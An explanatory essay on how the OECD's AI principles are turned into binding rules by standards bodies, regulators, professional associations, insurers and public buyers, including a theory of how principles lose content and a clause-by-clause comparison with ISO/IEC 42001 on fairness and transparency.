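# How standards bodies, regulators, professions, insurers and public buyers turn AI principles into binding rules

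## AI principles and the institutions that turn them into rules

AI principles are short, general statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. From the late 2010s on, governments, companies and international bodies published dozens of lists of them, which overlap heavily on fairness, transparency, safety, accountability and respect for human rights. These principles come with no test for compliance and no penalty for falling short. A principle becomes binding only when another institution writes it into a document that carries a penalty, such as a law, a supervisory rule, a professional code, a purchase contract or an insurance policy.

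### The OECD principles

Many later lists of AI principles build on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the resulting text that May as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of principles taken from it.

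Half of the text consists of recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and retraining workers. The other half is the five principles. They concern everyone, but most of the duties in them fall on "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who only deploy or operate it. In plain words:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
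2. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy, and should keep humans able to oversee the system.
3. AI actors should be open about their systems, tell people when they are dealing with one, and give those affected enough information to understand and challenge the output.
4. AI systems should work properly and safely throughout their life, even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves.
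5. AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep records that let others trace what happened, and manage risk at every stage.

The OECD AI Principles use "should" throughout and qualify most of the duties. How much AI actors have to do depends on the setting and on what current technology allows, and they owe people a plain explanation only "where feasible and useful". The OECD set no thresholds or deadlines and named nobody to check compliance. This leaves almost every practical question open, but it was probably unavoidable in a text that dozens of governments had to accept and that covers everything from spam filters to medical devices.

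The OECD has revised its Recommendation on AI twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A broader revision in May 2024 added language on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and the ability to override or shut down a harmful system. It also moved the passages on traceability and risk management under accountability. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, compared the two versions and counted three new provisions alongside those that were amended or moved.

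One of the smaller 2024 edits to the OECD's AI principles changed the information that people harmed by an AI system should receive. Under the 2019 wording, they were to be able to challenge the outcome using plain, easy-to-understand information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 wording splits this into two duties. AI actors should give plain information about the factors and logic where this is feasible and useful, and should separately give people who are adversely affected the information that enables them to challenge the outcome. The OECD describes the change as a clarification, but it also means that the information needed for a challenge no longer has to be plain.

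The OECD's AI principles started with 42 adherents. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By the 2024 revision, the OECD (2024) counted 47, including the European Union. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which brings the total to 48, although the OECD's overview page still listed 47 a year later.

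These governments have signed up to an OECD Recommendation. OECD Recommendations "are not legally binding", unlike OECD Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain. Recommendations express a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to implement them. Companies are not parties to the Recommendation, which only "calls on" them to act. Follow-up consists of reports on implementation, which the responsible committee must produce within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. Since February 2026 the OECD (2026) has also published an index that tracks countries' progress. For companies, the OECD issued *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in 2026, which sets out a six-step process for finding and dealing with harms and also rests on voluntary principles.

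The Recommendation's definition of an AI system has passed into binding law with little trouble. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use it in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. A definition is easy to copy into a legal text because it settles what the rules cover. A principle such as "be fair" cannot work as a rule until someone decides what counts as unfair, who measures it and what happens when it is found.

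### Five kinds of intermediary

The institutions that make those decisions stand between the governments that agreed the principles and the organisations that must act on them.

**Standards bodies** are mostly private non-profit organisations where experts, largely from industry, agree on technical documents. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes their work as voluntary and consensus-based, but adds that in China the state has traditionally had much more control. The main international bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on the subject. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC. ISO's review of 2024, *Shaping the future through standards*, reports total revenue of 49.9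 million Swiss francs. About 45% came from the fees of its national members and another 44% from selling standards, directly or through royalties on members' sales. This reliance on sales partly explains why a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds to read. The accounts leave out the largest contribution, the experts' working time, which their employers usually pay for.

**Sector regulators** are public authorities with legal power over one industry or one type of risk, such as banking, medicines, aviation or personal data. Their funding comes from taxes, fees from the firms they supervise, or both. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority charges fees to financial firms, while the US Food and Drug Administration combines money from Congress with fees from manufacturers. Regulators issue formal rules, guidance, letters to firms and decisions in individual cases.

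**Professional associations** write codes of conduct for an occupation and are funded by members' fees. Their power depends largely on whether they control the licence to practise. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, can end a career, while a voluntary society like the Association for Computing Machinery can at worst expel a member, who may go on working. Most countries require no licence to write software, so professional associations have far more power over the doctor or lawyer who uses an AI system than over the engineer who built it.

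**Insurers** take premiums in return for a promise to pay for certain losses. They write the policy, which sets out the losses it covers, the losses it excludes, and what the customer must do to stay covered. They also send applicants questionnaires before agreeing to insure them, and these may put pressure on a firm long before it makes a claim.

**Public buyers** are the ministries, hospitals, school districts and city councils that buy AI systems with taxpayers' money. They write calls for tender and contracts, which a large buyer can use to set terms that no legislature has voted on, though only for suppliers that want its business.

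### How a voluntary text comes to bind

There are five main routes, and they differ in who holds the penalty.

| Route | Consequence of non-compliance | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in law | Fine, order to fix or withdraw a product, exclusion from the market | Enforcement authorities and courts |
| Supervision | Fine, limits on the business, loss of authorisation | The sector regulator, usually subject to appeal |
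| Professional discipline | Warning, conditions on practice, suspension, loss of licence | The licensing body or its tribunal |
| Contract term | Lost bid, withheld payment, termination, damages | The buyer, with the courts behind it |
| Condition of insurance | Refused claim, higher premium, no renewal | The insurer, unless a court or arbitrator overrules it |

The last column lists no standards bodies. ISO can publish a requirement but cannot punish anyone for ignoring it, and independent auditors, not ISO, issue the certificates that bear its name. A standard therefore needs a lawmaker, regulator, buyer or insurer to make it binding.

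Lawmakers can give standards more or less legal force. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes laws that make a standard compulsory from laws that accept it as one of several ways to comply. US workplace safety rules often refer to standards from a private body, the American National Standards Institute. The European Union generally takes the second approach. Following a harmonised standard is optional but earns a presumption of conformity, which means authorities initially assume that the product is lawful. A government can also write the detailed requirements itself. The US federal standard for child car seats has more than 18,000 words, compared with fewer than 120 in the OECD's transparency principle, and gives the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes.

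There is disagreement about whether lawmakers should rely on standards in this way. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents business, favours it. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that governments that refer to existing standards avoid writing national technical requirements that raise costs and split markets, and suggests that they treat conformity with a standard as conformity with the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries about who then makes the moral choices. For example, European officials have asked standards committees to address the "representativeness" of data, and it is not obvious whether that is a mathematical, legal or ethical question. The ICC concedes that standards cannot extend regulation or replace government. But if the law says "representative" and the standard provides the only workable test, the committee has in practice decided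 much of what the law requires.

Regulators can supervise the use of AI without writing new rules. A regulator that can already require a bank to manage risk soundly can announce that it expects the same for the bank's AI models, then act on that expectation at the next inspection. Similarly, professional bodies can apply a general duty of competence to discipline a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations. Both routes are quick to start but depend on an authority that is willing to bring cases.

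Contracts and insurance policies bind only those who sign them. A supplier that dislikes a city's terms can sell elsewhere, and a firm that cannot meet an insurer's condition may go uninsured and bear the risk itself, unless the law requires insurance. For those who do sign, penalties can be quick, because a buyer can withhold payment without first winning a court case.

Courts put looser pressure on companies to follow standards. A judge deciding whether a company was careless may treat a published standard as evidence of reasonable behaviour, even if no law or contract mentions it. Following the standard then helps the company's defence but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

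### Normative and informative text

Even after a standard becomes binding, organisations do not have to follow all of it. Standards bodies label each part as normative or informative. An organisation must follow the normative text to claim compliance. Informative text is there to help, and an auditor cannot fail an organisation for disregarding it.

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It shows how much it can matter whether an annex is labelled normative or informative. Annexes A and B, which contain controls and guidance on applying them, are normative, while Annexes C and D are informative. The contents list of the final draft shows "Fairness", "Accountability" and "Transparency and explainability" as headings in Annex C, as objectives that an organisation might choose to have.

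Normative text in a standard contains recommendations as well as requirements. Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The labels "normative" and "informative" govern only claims to comply with the standard. A buyer can copy an informative annex into a contract, and it then binds the supplier like any other term.

### One sentence, two routes

The last part of the transparency principle says that AI actors should provide information to "enable those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output". For example, a city might use software to rank applications for social housing, and an applicant might end up near the bottom.

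On the first route, a standards committee takes up the sentence. The closest normative headings in the ISO/IEC draft are "System documentation and information for users" and "Information for interested parties". The applicant counts as an interested party because the ISO/IEC definition includes anyone a decision can affect. If the city buys only from certified suppliers, an auditor visits the software company to examine its procedures and records. A company that fails gets no certificate and loses the sale. The principle now has a consequence, but the applicant has no part in the arrangement, which is between the company, the auditor and the city.

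Under the second route, the city's lawyers write their own clause. It might require the supplier to send the city the main factors behind any individual ranking within ten working days of a request, in language an applicant can follow, and allow the city to withhold payment if the supplier does not. This is far more exact than anything the OECD wrote, because it sets a deadline, names a recipient and puts money at stake. But the information goes to the city, and the applicant can use it to contest the ranking only if the city has an appeals procedure, which the clause does not address.

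Translation here means all the choices that turn a general aim into something a particular person can check and penalise. Each version of the sentence added precision and a penalty, but the applicant's ability to challenge the result either disappeared or came to depend on someone else. Content can be lost through omission, narrowing, substitution or deferral, and theory gives reasons to expect each.

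## Theory: why content may be lost on the way

### Four kinds of loss

Under the OECD principles, people should be able to oversee an AI system and override it when it misbehaves. Suppose a hospital is buying software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and its lawyers have to write this principle of human oversight into the contract.

They might cover price, security and delivery but never mention oversight. This is *omission*, where part of the principle has no counterpart in the binding text. They might require an override button, which is easy to check, but not that nurses have the time and training to use it. This is *narrowing*, which reduces a broad principle to one measurable part. They might require the supplier to keep a written oversight policy, which the supplier can do even if nobody on the ward can change a ranking. This is *substitution*, where a duty to have a process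 or a document replaces a duty to reach a result. Finally, they might require "appropriate" oversight and let the supplier decide what that means. This is *deferral*, because the text leaves the hard choice to the organisation that must comply.

These terms are not standard in the literature, and one clause can fit several of them. Some losses are harmless. For example, the hospital may leave out oversight because medical device law already covers it. All four terms describe a gap between the principle and the binding text. A gap between the text and everyday practice is called *decoupling*, and it can occur even when the contract is excellent.

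### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Many lists of AI principles closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. The medical principles have influenced how doctors behave. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the comparison is a misleading guide to what AI principles will achieve, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

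One is a common aim. A doctor and a patient may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to be well, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. A software company's main duty is to its shareholders, and the people its product affects are often not its customers. Deciding what "fair" should mean then becomes a contest between parties with different aims. Hospitals also face financial pressure, as Mittelstadt acknowledges, but strict rules protect their patients.

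AI development also lacks medicine's history, in which scandals forced doctors to spell out their duties. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields and may never find out whom their decisions harmed, which makes it harder for them to build up similar lessons.

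The third gap is in methods. Doctors rarely reason directly from principles, because ethics committees, licensing boards and earlier cases have already turned them into working rules. Methods for designing software around values exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities. Mittelstadt adds that agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules derived from it, so each step needs its own justification. Dozens of governments, for example, have endorsed fairness without necessarily endorsing any particular test of it.

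The last gap is accountability. Few AI developers hold a licence that can be revoked, and in 2019 the people they harmed had few remedies comparable to a malpractice claim outside areas such as data protection.

If Mittelstadt is right, deferral should be common, because developers must interpret contested words as they see fit. Narrowing should be common too, because developers tend to prefer versions of a principle they can compute.

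The point about accountability is weaker now that the EU has an AI Act with fines. Mittelstadt allowed that a principled approach would count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear duties to users and to the people whose data AI systems use. The Act only partly fits that description. According to *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act's core follows Europe's product safety regime and treats AI systems as products. A manufacturer's duty to make a product safe is weaker than a doctor's duty to act in a patient's interests. The argument is also about developers, whereas many users of AI, such as banks and hospitals, have long-established regulators and professional rules, so less should be lost when those institutions turn principles into rules.

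### Why fairness forces a choice

Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people can understand it differently in good faith. The problem is worse for some common measures of fairness, because no system can satisfy all of them at once.

This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes this as a dispute about which notion of fairness to measure. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg,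 Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both sides' notions of fairness at once.

For example, suppose a city uses software to flag benefit claims that may contain errors. It receives 100 claims from each of two groups, and 50 of group A's claims contain errors, compared with 20 of group B's. The city wants the software to treat the groups equally in two ways. The software should catch 80% of the faulty claims in each group (the true positive rate), and 80% of the claims it flags in each group should be faulty (the precision).

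| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 50 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 50 | 80 |
| Faulty claims flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Correct claims flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

Someone in group A who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to face an investigation as someone in group B who did the same. This follows from arithmetic, whatever the software's design. If *p* is the share of claims that are faulty, then:

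false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

With precision and the true positive rate fixed, the false positive rate depends only on *p*, which differs between the groups.

The city can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If it raises group B's rate to 20%, the software flags 16 correct claims alongside the 16 faulty ones, and precision for group B falls to 50%. If it lowers group A's rate to 5% and keeps precision at 80%, the software catches only 10 of group A's 50 faulty claims. More accurate software narrows the gap, but the gap disappears only if the software flags no correct claims or the groups have the same share of faulty claims. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for risk scores. Three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups' underlying rates are equal: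 a given score means the same thing in both groups, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out negative.

A standards committee that wants a testable fairness rule must therefore decide who bears the errors. It can choose one measure, which is narrowing, or let each organisation choose, which is deferral. Requiring organisations to report several measures and explain their choice is still deferral, though it produces better records. Other measures add further conflicts. The impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's, would show a large gap here because the software flags 50 claims in group A and 20 in group B.

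The proofs cover only certain statistical measures, and they do not show that safety or transparency involves the same conflict. They also assume that the data measure what they are meant to measure. Ratti discusses a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used health-risk algorithm that used past health care spending as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because people with poor access to care spend less on it. Yet it appeared well calibrated across races, so a rule that required only calibration could have allowed it.

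### What intermediaries want

The medical comparison and the fairness proofs show that someone has to finish the principles, but they don't show how that party will behave. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) model this in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*. They add an intermediary to the usual two parties, a regulator that makes a rule and a target that must follow it. The regulator uses the intermediary because it has something the regulator lacks, such as expertise, inspectors or public trust. They expect regulators to rely on intermediaries most when rules are broad or ambiguous or cover many sectors, and AI principles meet all three conditions. An intermediary that does enough of the interpretation becomes in effect a second regulator.

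Intermediaries also have their own goals, which is why *Enriching the RIT framework*, the conclusion to the same collection, treats their selection as an important issue. An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the client pays the fee and could hire someone else. In 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at a Karachi factory that accredited private auditors had recently certified. Even honest inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites, because it is cheaper and gives more consistent results. They therefore press regulators for requirements that documents can satisfy, which leads directly to substitution.

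The same reasoning gives different predictions for different intermediaries. An insurer has little reason to write a fairness duty into a policy unless unfair systems lead to claims, so it may well leave it out. A public buyer wants the system to arrive on time and may prefer a supplier's standard assurances to a long negotiation. A regulator with few investigators may concentrate on breaches it can prove from records.

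The people a rule is meant to protect may have no role in this, as with the applicant for social housing. The model allows for exceptions. Consumers' representatives sometimes sit on certification boards, and an extra institution can make regulation harder to corrupt because a company has to win over two bodies that watch each other. Content is most likely to be lost where the intermediary depends on the target for income and nobody checks its work. The model's weakness is that it is easy to find an interest that explains almost any outcome afterwards. A fair test requires identifying the intermediary's interests before looking at what it wrote.

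### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

Organisations that have to follow a rule also shape it. The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations need to look legitimate to outsiders, so they adopt the offices, policies and procedures that outsiders expect. Some of these structures get in the way of the work. To keep both, organisations separate the structures from the work by avoiding close inspection, leaving goals vague and assuming that staff are acting in good faith. For example, an AI ethics board can meet every month and write careful minutes while product teams release software as before, without anyone lying.

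Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity explains how such structures can change the law itself. Suppose a law bans discrimination without saying exactly what employers must do. Personnel managers and lawyers respond with anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures, which spread until they become standard practice. Judges then treat them as signs that an employer obeyed the law, and eventually infer from their presence alone that it did not discriminate. By this point the regulated organisations have largely defined what compliance means.

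*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required them to rule on something unobservable inside the organisation. AI cases will often have both features, since a rejected job applicant rarely has much money and can rarely see how the software works.

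This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most theories about AI governance, but it comes from one field of American law and the sample ends in 1999. Opinions also cover only the disputes that reached a judge. Deference does harm only if the procedures fail to prevent discrimination, and the wording of an opinion cannot show whether they fail.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies the theory to AI governance inside companies and concludes that AI policy goes through the same process. It draws on Ari Waldman's work on privacy law, where ambiguous, process-oriented rules gave companies' lawyers, consultants and compliance staff the chance to define what the law meant. Something similar may be happening in Europe. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that the bodies writing standards for high-risk AI systems missed their August 2025 deadline, and that providers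 are meanwhile defining compliance for themselves. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties became law in July 2026, giving those definitions more time to become normal practice. It is not yet known whether courts will accept them.

### The case for leaving principles open

Ratti thinks that critics who treat vagueness as a defect, as most of these arguments do, expect principles to work like rules. People follow rules but weigh principles against each other. Drawing on Wiggins and Jones, Ratti compares principles to a constitution, which is supposed to give general direction and leave communities to work out specific standards. The model is the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out three deliberately general principles for research on human subjects. People who disagreed about particular experiments could still accept all three.

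This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses principles as meaningless, but the analogy holds only if some institution can enforce the principles. Courts in many countries can strike down laws that violate the constitution, and research ethics boards can stop a study. The OECD cannot strike down a standard or stop a contract that ignores its principles.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the most detailed case for letting private bodies fill the gaps. They argue that AI will need detailed specifications in any case, so what matters is who writes them. No available option is ideal, and it is a mistake to reject standards for falling short of a perfect regulator that does not exist. Compared with real regulators, they see four advantages in standards bodies:

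- Standards have to win users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. When a government mandates a poor specification, everyone is stuck with it.
- The people who build AI systems help write the standards, and governments struggle to match the salaries that such experts earn.
- Standards bodies can move faster. The EU drafted its AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use, and had to rework the draft after ChatGPT appeared.
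- Companies can follow one standard in many countries, which is also part of the ICC's case for standards.

Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a standard against bias may cost a company money without any immediate benefit, so some companies will ignore it. They expect the threat of regulation, existing discrimination law and public criticism to push companies to comply. Another drawback is that large firms can afford full-time standards specialists. If civil society members made up only 15% of participants, a body using the usual definition of consensus could in theory adopt a standard even if most of them objected. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each stakeholder group as one remedy. They criticise ISO and the IEC for offering independent experts and civil society no direct way to take part, and for the price of their standards. They also accept that bias benchmarks involve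 value judgments, but think a well-designed committee can reasonably make them.

The argument from competition is weaker for fairness than for Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi users could tell which technology worked better and choose it, but a person rejected by biased software has no say in which standard the company follows. Competition also weakens once a law favours one standard, as the EU does by granting a presumption of conformity to systems that follow harmonised standards. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, in the same issue of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes the Act as a "legal exoskeleton" around a "softer belly" of technical standards, and warns that this design threatens the Act's substance and legitimacy.

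Still, Mueller and Yoo are right to insist on a realistic comparison. A standard that drops half of a principle gives us reason to prefer regulation only if a regulator would have kept more of it.

### What would count as evidence

When a principle is vague, it is hard to tell what has been lost. The safest approach is to count as lost only what the original clearly contains, such as the ability of people harmed by a system to challenge its output. Comparing texts can then reveal all four kinds of loss, but explaining them requires records of who proposed and removed the wording. Detecting decoupling requires observing what organisations do. None of this evidence could refute the fairness proofs, but it can show how often their conditions apply and whether rule-writers admit that they have made a choice.

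| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI development lacks medicine's foundations | Rules for developers narrow or defer more than rules for doctors or banks that use AI | Developers agree on specific norms and enforce them without a licensing system, or rules in medicine are just as vague |
| Intermediaries follow their own interests | What each one drops matches interests identified in advance, and drafting records show the same motive | Very different intermediaries drop the same content, or accept duties that cost them money |
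| Organisations define compliance and courts defer | Company procedures come first, and judges or regulators later accept them as proof | Judges and regulators look past the procedures and penalise bad results |
| Organisations decouple paper from practice | Documents are in order but decisions stay the same | Decisions change after a rule takes effect, and change more than in similar organisations outside its scope |
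| Communities fill in principles well | Later texts close gaps with specific duties, and people affected by AI help write them | Gaps stay open, or the companies that must comply fill them alone |
| Private standards outperform regulation | Standards keep more of a principle than comparable government rules, and companies adopt them | Companies avoid the costly parts, or government rules keep more and adapt as quickly |

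## Comparing texts: the OECD principles and ISO's AI standards

The most direct way to see what happens to a principle in a standard is to compare the two texts. ISO/IEC 42001 suits this comparison because companies have begun to use it. The 50 AI standards experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* described this as unusual, since most international AI standards have had little uptake so far.

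### The definition of an AI system

The OECD currently defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3 of the EU AI Act repeats this almost word for word. The main difference is that the OECD notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in autonomy and in their ability to adapt after release, while the Act includes both in the definition itself. The Act uses the word "may" for adaptation, so software that stops learning once it is on sale still counts. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the new version when it revised its definition in November 2023.

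ISO's definition of an AI system is closer to the OECD's earlier one. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard from 2022. It describes an engineered system that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives". The OECD used the same phrase in 2019 but dropped it in 2023 to make clear that objectives can also be implicit. The change makes little difference for software that ranks loan applicants, because someone decided what it was for. It could matter more for a general chatbot, which people use for purposes its makers never specified. In practice, nearly any system that meets one of these definitions will meet the others. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft amendment to the vocabulary standard, adds terms for generative AI, such as prompt engineering and hallucination.

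### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO builds all its management system standards on one template, with the same clause numbers, the same titles and much of the same text. A company that already follows ISO's standard for quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001) will therefore recognise most of ISO/IEC 42001. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements.

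| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, whom its AI affects and what they require | Which of those requirements to address |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Most of the policy's content |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | Which risks are acceptable and what the objectives are |
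| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | What competence the work needs |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | How often to repeat them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, audit itself and report to top management | What to measure and how |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements | Whether it needs to remove the cause |

Some of this freedom is unavoidable in a text meant for any organisation of any size, from a hospital to a games studio. The template also affects which subjects the clauses mention. Every organisation must determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, because ISO puts that requirement in all its management system standards, but none of the seven clauses mentions fairness, bias or transparency.

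Most of the material specific to AI is in clause 6. An organisation first sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It then identifies risks, estimates their consequences and likelihood, and decides which to treat first. To treat a risk, it chooses *controls*, which are measures that change the risk, such as a test, a review or a policy.

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, covering matters such as data, documentation, suppliers and information for outsiders. The organisation must check its chosen controls against this list to make sure it has not missed any necessary ones. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for what it included and excluded.

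Annex A is normative, but no single control in it is compulsory. Control A.8.3, for example, calls for a way for outsiders to report harm caused by an AI system. The company that sells a city its software for ranking social housing applications might exclude this control and write that the city deals with applicants. An auditor could object that this reason contradicts the company's own risk assessment, but could not insist on the control merely because Annex A lists it. The decision is thus deferred to the company, but it has to give a written reason that someone else can examine, whereas a company that ignores one of the OECD's principles does not have to explain why.

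Many of the controls also make it easy to substitute documentation for action. Twenty-five of the 38 require the organisation to "document" something, such as a policy, a deployment plan or the origin of its data. A few go further. For example, one requires the organisation to ensure that the data it uses meet quality requirements, but the organisation writes those requirements itself.

The *AI system impact assessment* is stricter because it is in the main clauses, so an organisation cannot exclude it. The organisation must work out what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result, take it into account when assessing risks, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or before significant changes. These requirements are more concrete than anything in the OECD principles, which recommend risk management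 at every stage without describing how to do it.

However, even the worst assessment result does not oblige an organisation to withdraw a system. Managers can accept whatever risk remains after treatment. The organisation may share the result "where appropriate" with interested parties it selects, so a housing applicant might never learn that the assessment exists.

### Fairness

The OECD lists fairness among the values that AI actors should respect, along with non-discrimination, equality and social justice. It also names harmful bias as a risk they should manage. In ISO/IEC 42001, the word "fairness" appears in the introduction, which imposes no duties, and next in Annex B. The standard omits fairness if one looks only at its requirements, because the word appears in neither the main clauses nor any of the 38 controls.

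An organisation must consider Annex B's guidance on the controls but does not have to follow it or explain why it did not. The annex lists fairness as one of several areas an impact assessment can cover and as an example of an objective an organisation might choose. An organisation that chooses it should build it into every stage of development, from the first specification to final testing. Under the most demanding passage, which concerns data, organisations should consider how bias affects fairness and adjust their data and models until the result is "acceptable for the use case". The guidance does not specify who decides what is acceptable, which leaves the decision to the organisation.

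The standard can address fairness indirectly, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including discrimination law. This works well for a bank in a country with strict equality rules, where an auditor can check whether the bank has a process for following them. But fairness then depends on the law, because the standard supplies only the process. As Roberts and Ziosi point out, discrimination law may also miss harmful bias that is not strictly illegal, such as stereotypes in a chatbot's answers.

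ISO and the IEC have also published documents about bias. Annex B refers readers to one of them, the informative technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027. Roberts and Ziosi describe it as treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without dealing directly with fairness. Treating bias this way narrows the principle of fairness. If a company trains software to predict which applicants its managers would have hired, and the managers preferred men, the software can be both accurate and unfair.

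A later specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), discusses where bias comes from, how to measure it statistically and how to reduce it. It covers systems that assign a category (classification) or predict a number (regression). Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to large language models, which generate text. A company can compare the shares of male and female applicants that its software invites to interview, but defining a fair distribution of sentences is much harder.

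### Transparency

The OECD's transparency principle contains four duties, and each one loses something in ISO/IEC 42001.

| OECD duty | Closest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Foster a general understanding of AI systems, including their limitations | Control A.8.2: determine and provide the "necessary information" to users | Narrowing to users, and deferral of what is necessary |
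| Make people aware that they are dealing with AI | Guidance in Annex B that users should be able to tell | Narrowing to users, and deferral because the guidance is optional |
| Give those affected plain information about the factors and logic behind an output, where feasible and useful | Explainability as a possible objective in Annex C | Deferral |
| Give those adversely affected the information to challenge an output | None; control A.8.3 offers a way to report harm | Omission |

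The narrowing to users matters because the people who use a system are often not the people it affects. In the housing example, the users are the city's staff, and the applicant is an "interested party". The control titled "Information for interested parties" requires an organisation only to determine and document its obligations to report information to such parties. If the company has no legal duty to tell applicants anything, it can satisfy this control by recording that.

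ISO/IEC 42001 preserves more of what the OECD principles say about traceability. The OECD wants AI actors to make data, processes and decisions traceable, and the standard has controls for recording where data came from and for keeping event logs, at least while the system is in use. Traceability is largely a matter of keeping records, so it fits easily into a management system standard. The standard is weaker on human oversight. Annex B mentions reviewers with the authority to override a system's decisions, but no control requires them.

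These labels depend partly on how one reads the standard. A reader who gives full weight to Annex B would find little omission and much deferral. Official comparisons are often even more generous, because they match subjects and ignore how strong the wording is. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has mapped its AI risk framework onto the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matches an item calling for "transparent policies, procedures, and other controls" to three clauses on assessing and treating risk. In the published standard, none of the three uses the word "transparent", and the nearest equivalent is a requirement that organisations make their controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

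### Two meanings of risk

Both ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act require organisations to manage risk, but they define it differently.

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it only as the "effect of uncertainty", with a note explaining that an effect can be positive or negative. Objectives are mentioned in clause 6, which requires an organisation to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so it covers only negative effects and doesn't refer to an organisation's objectives.

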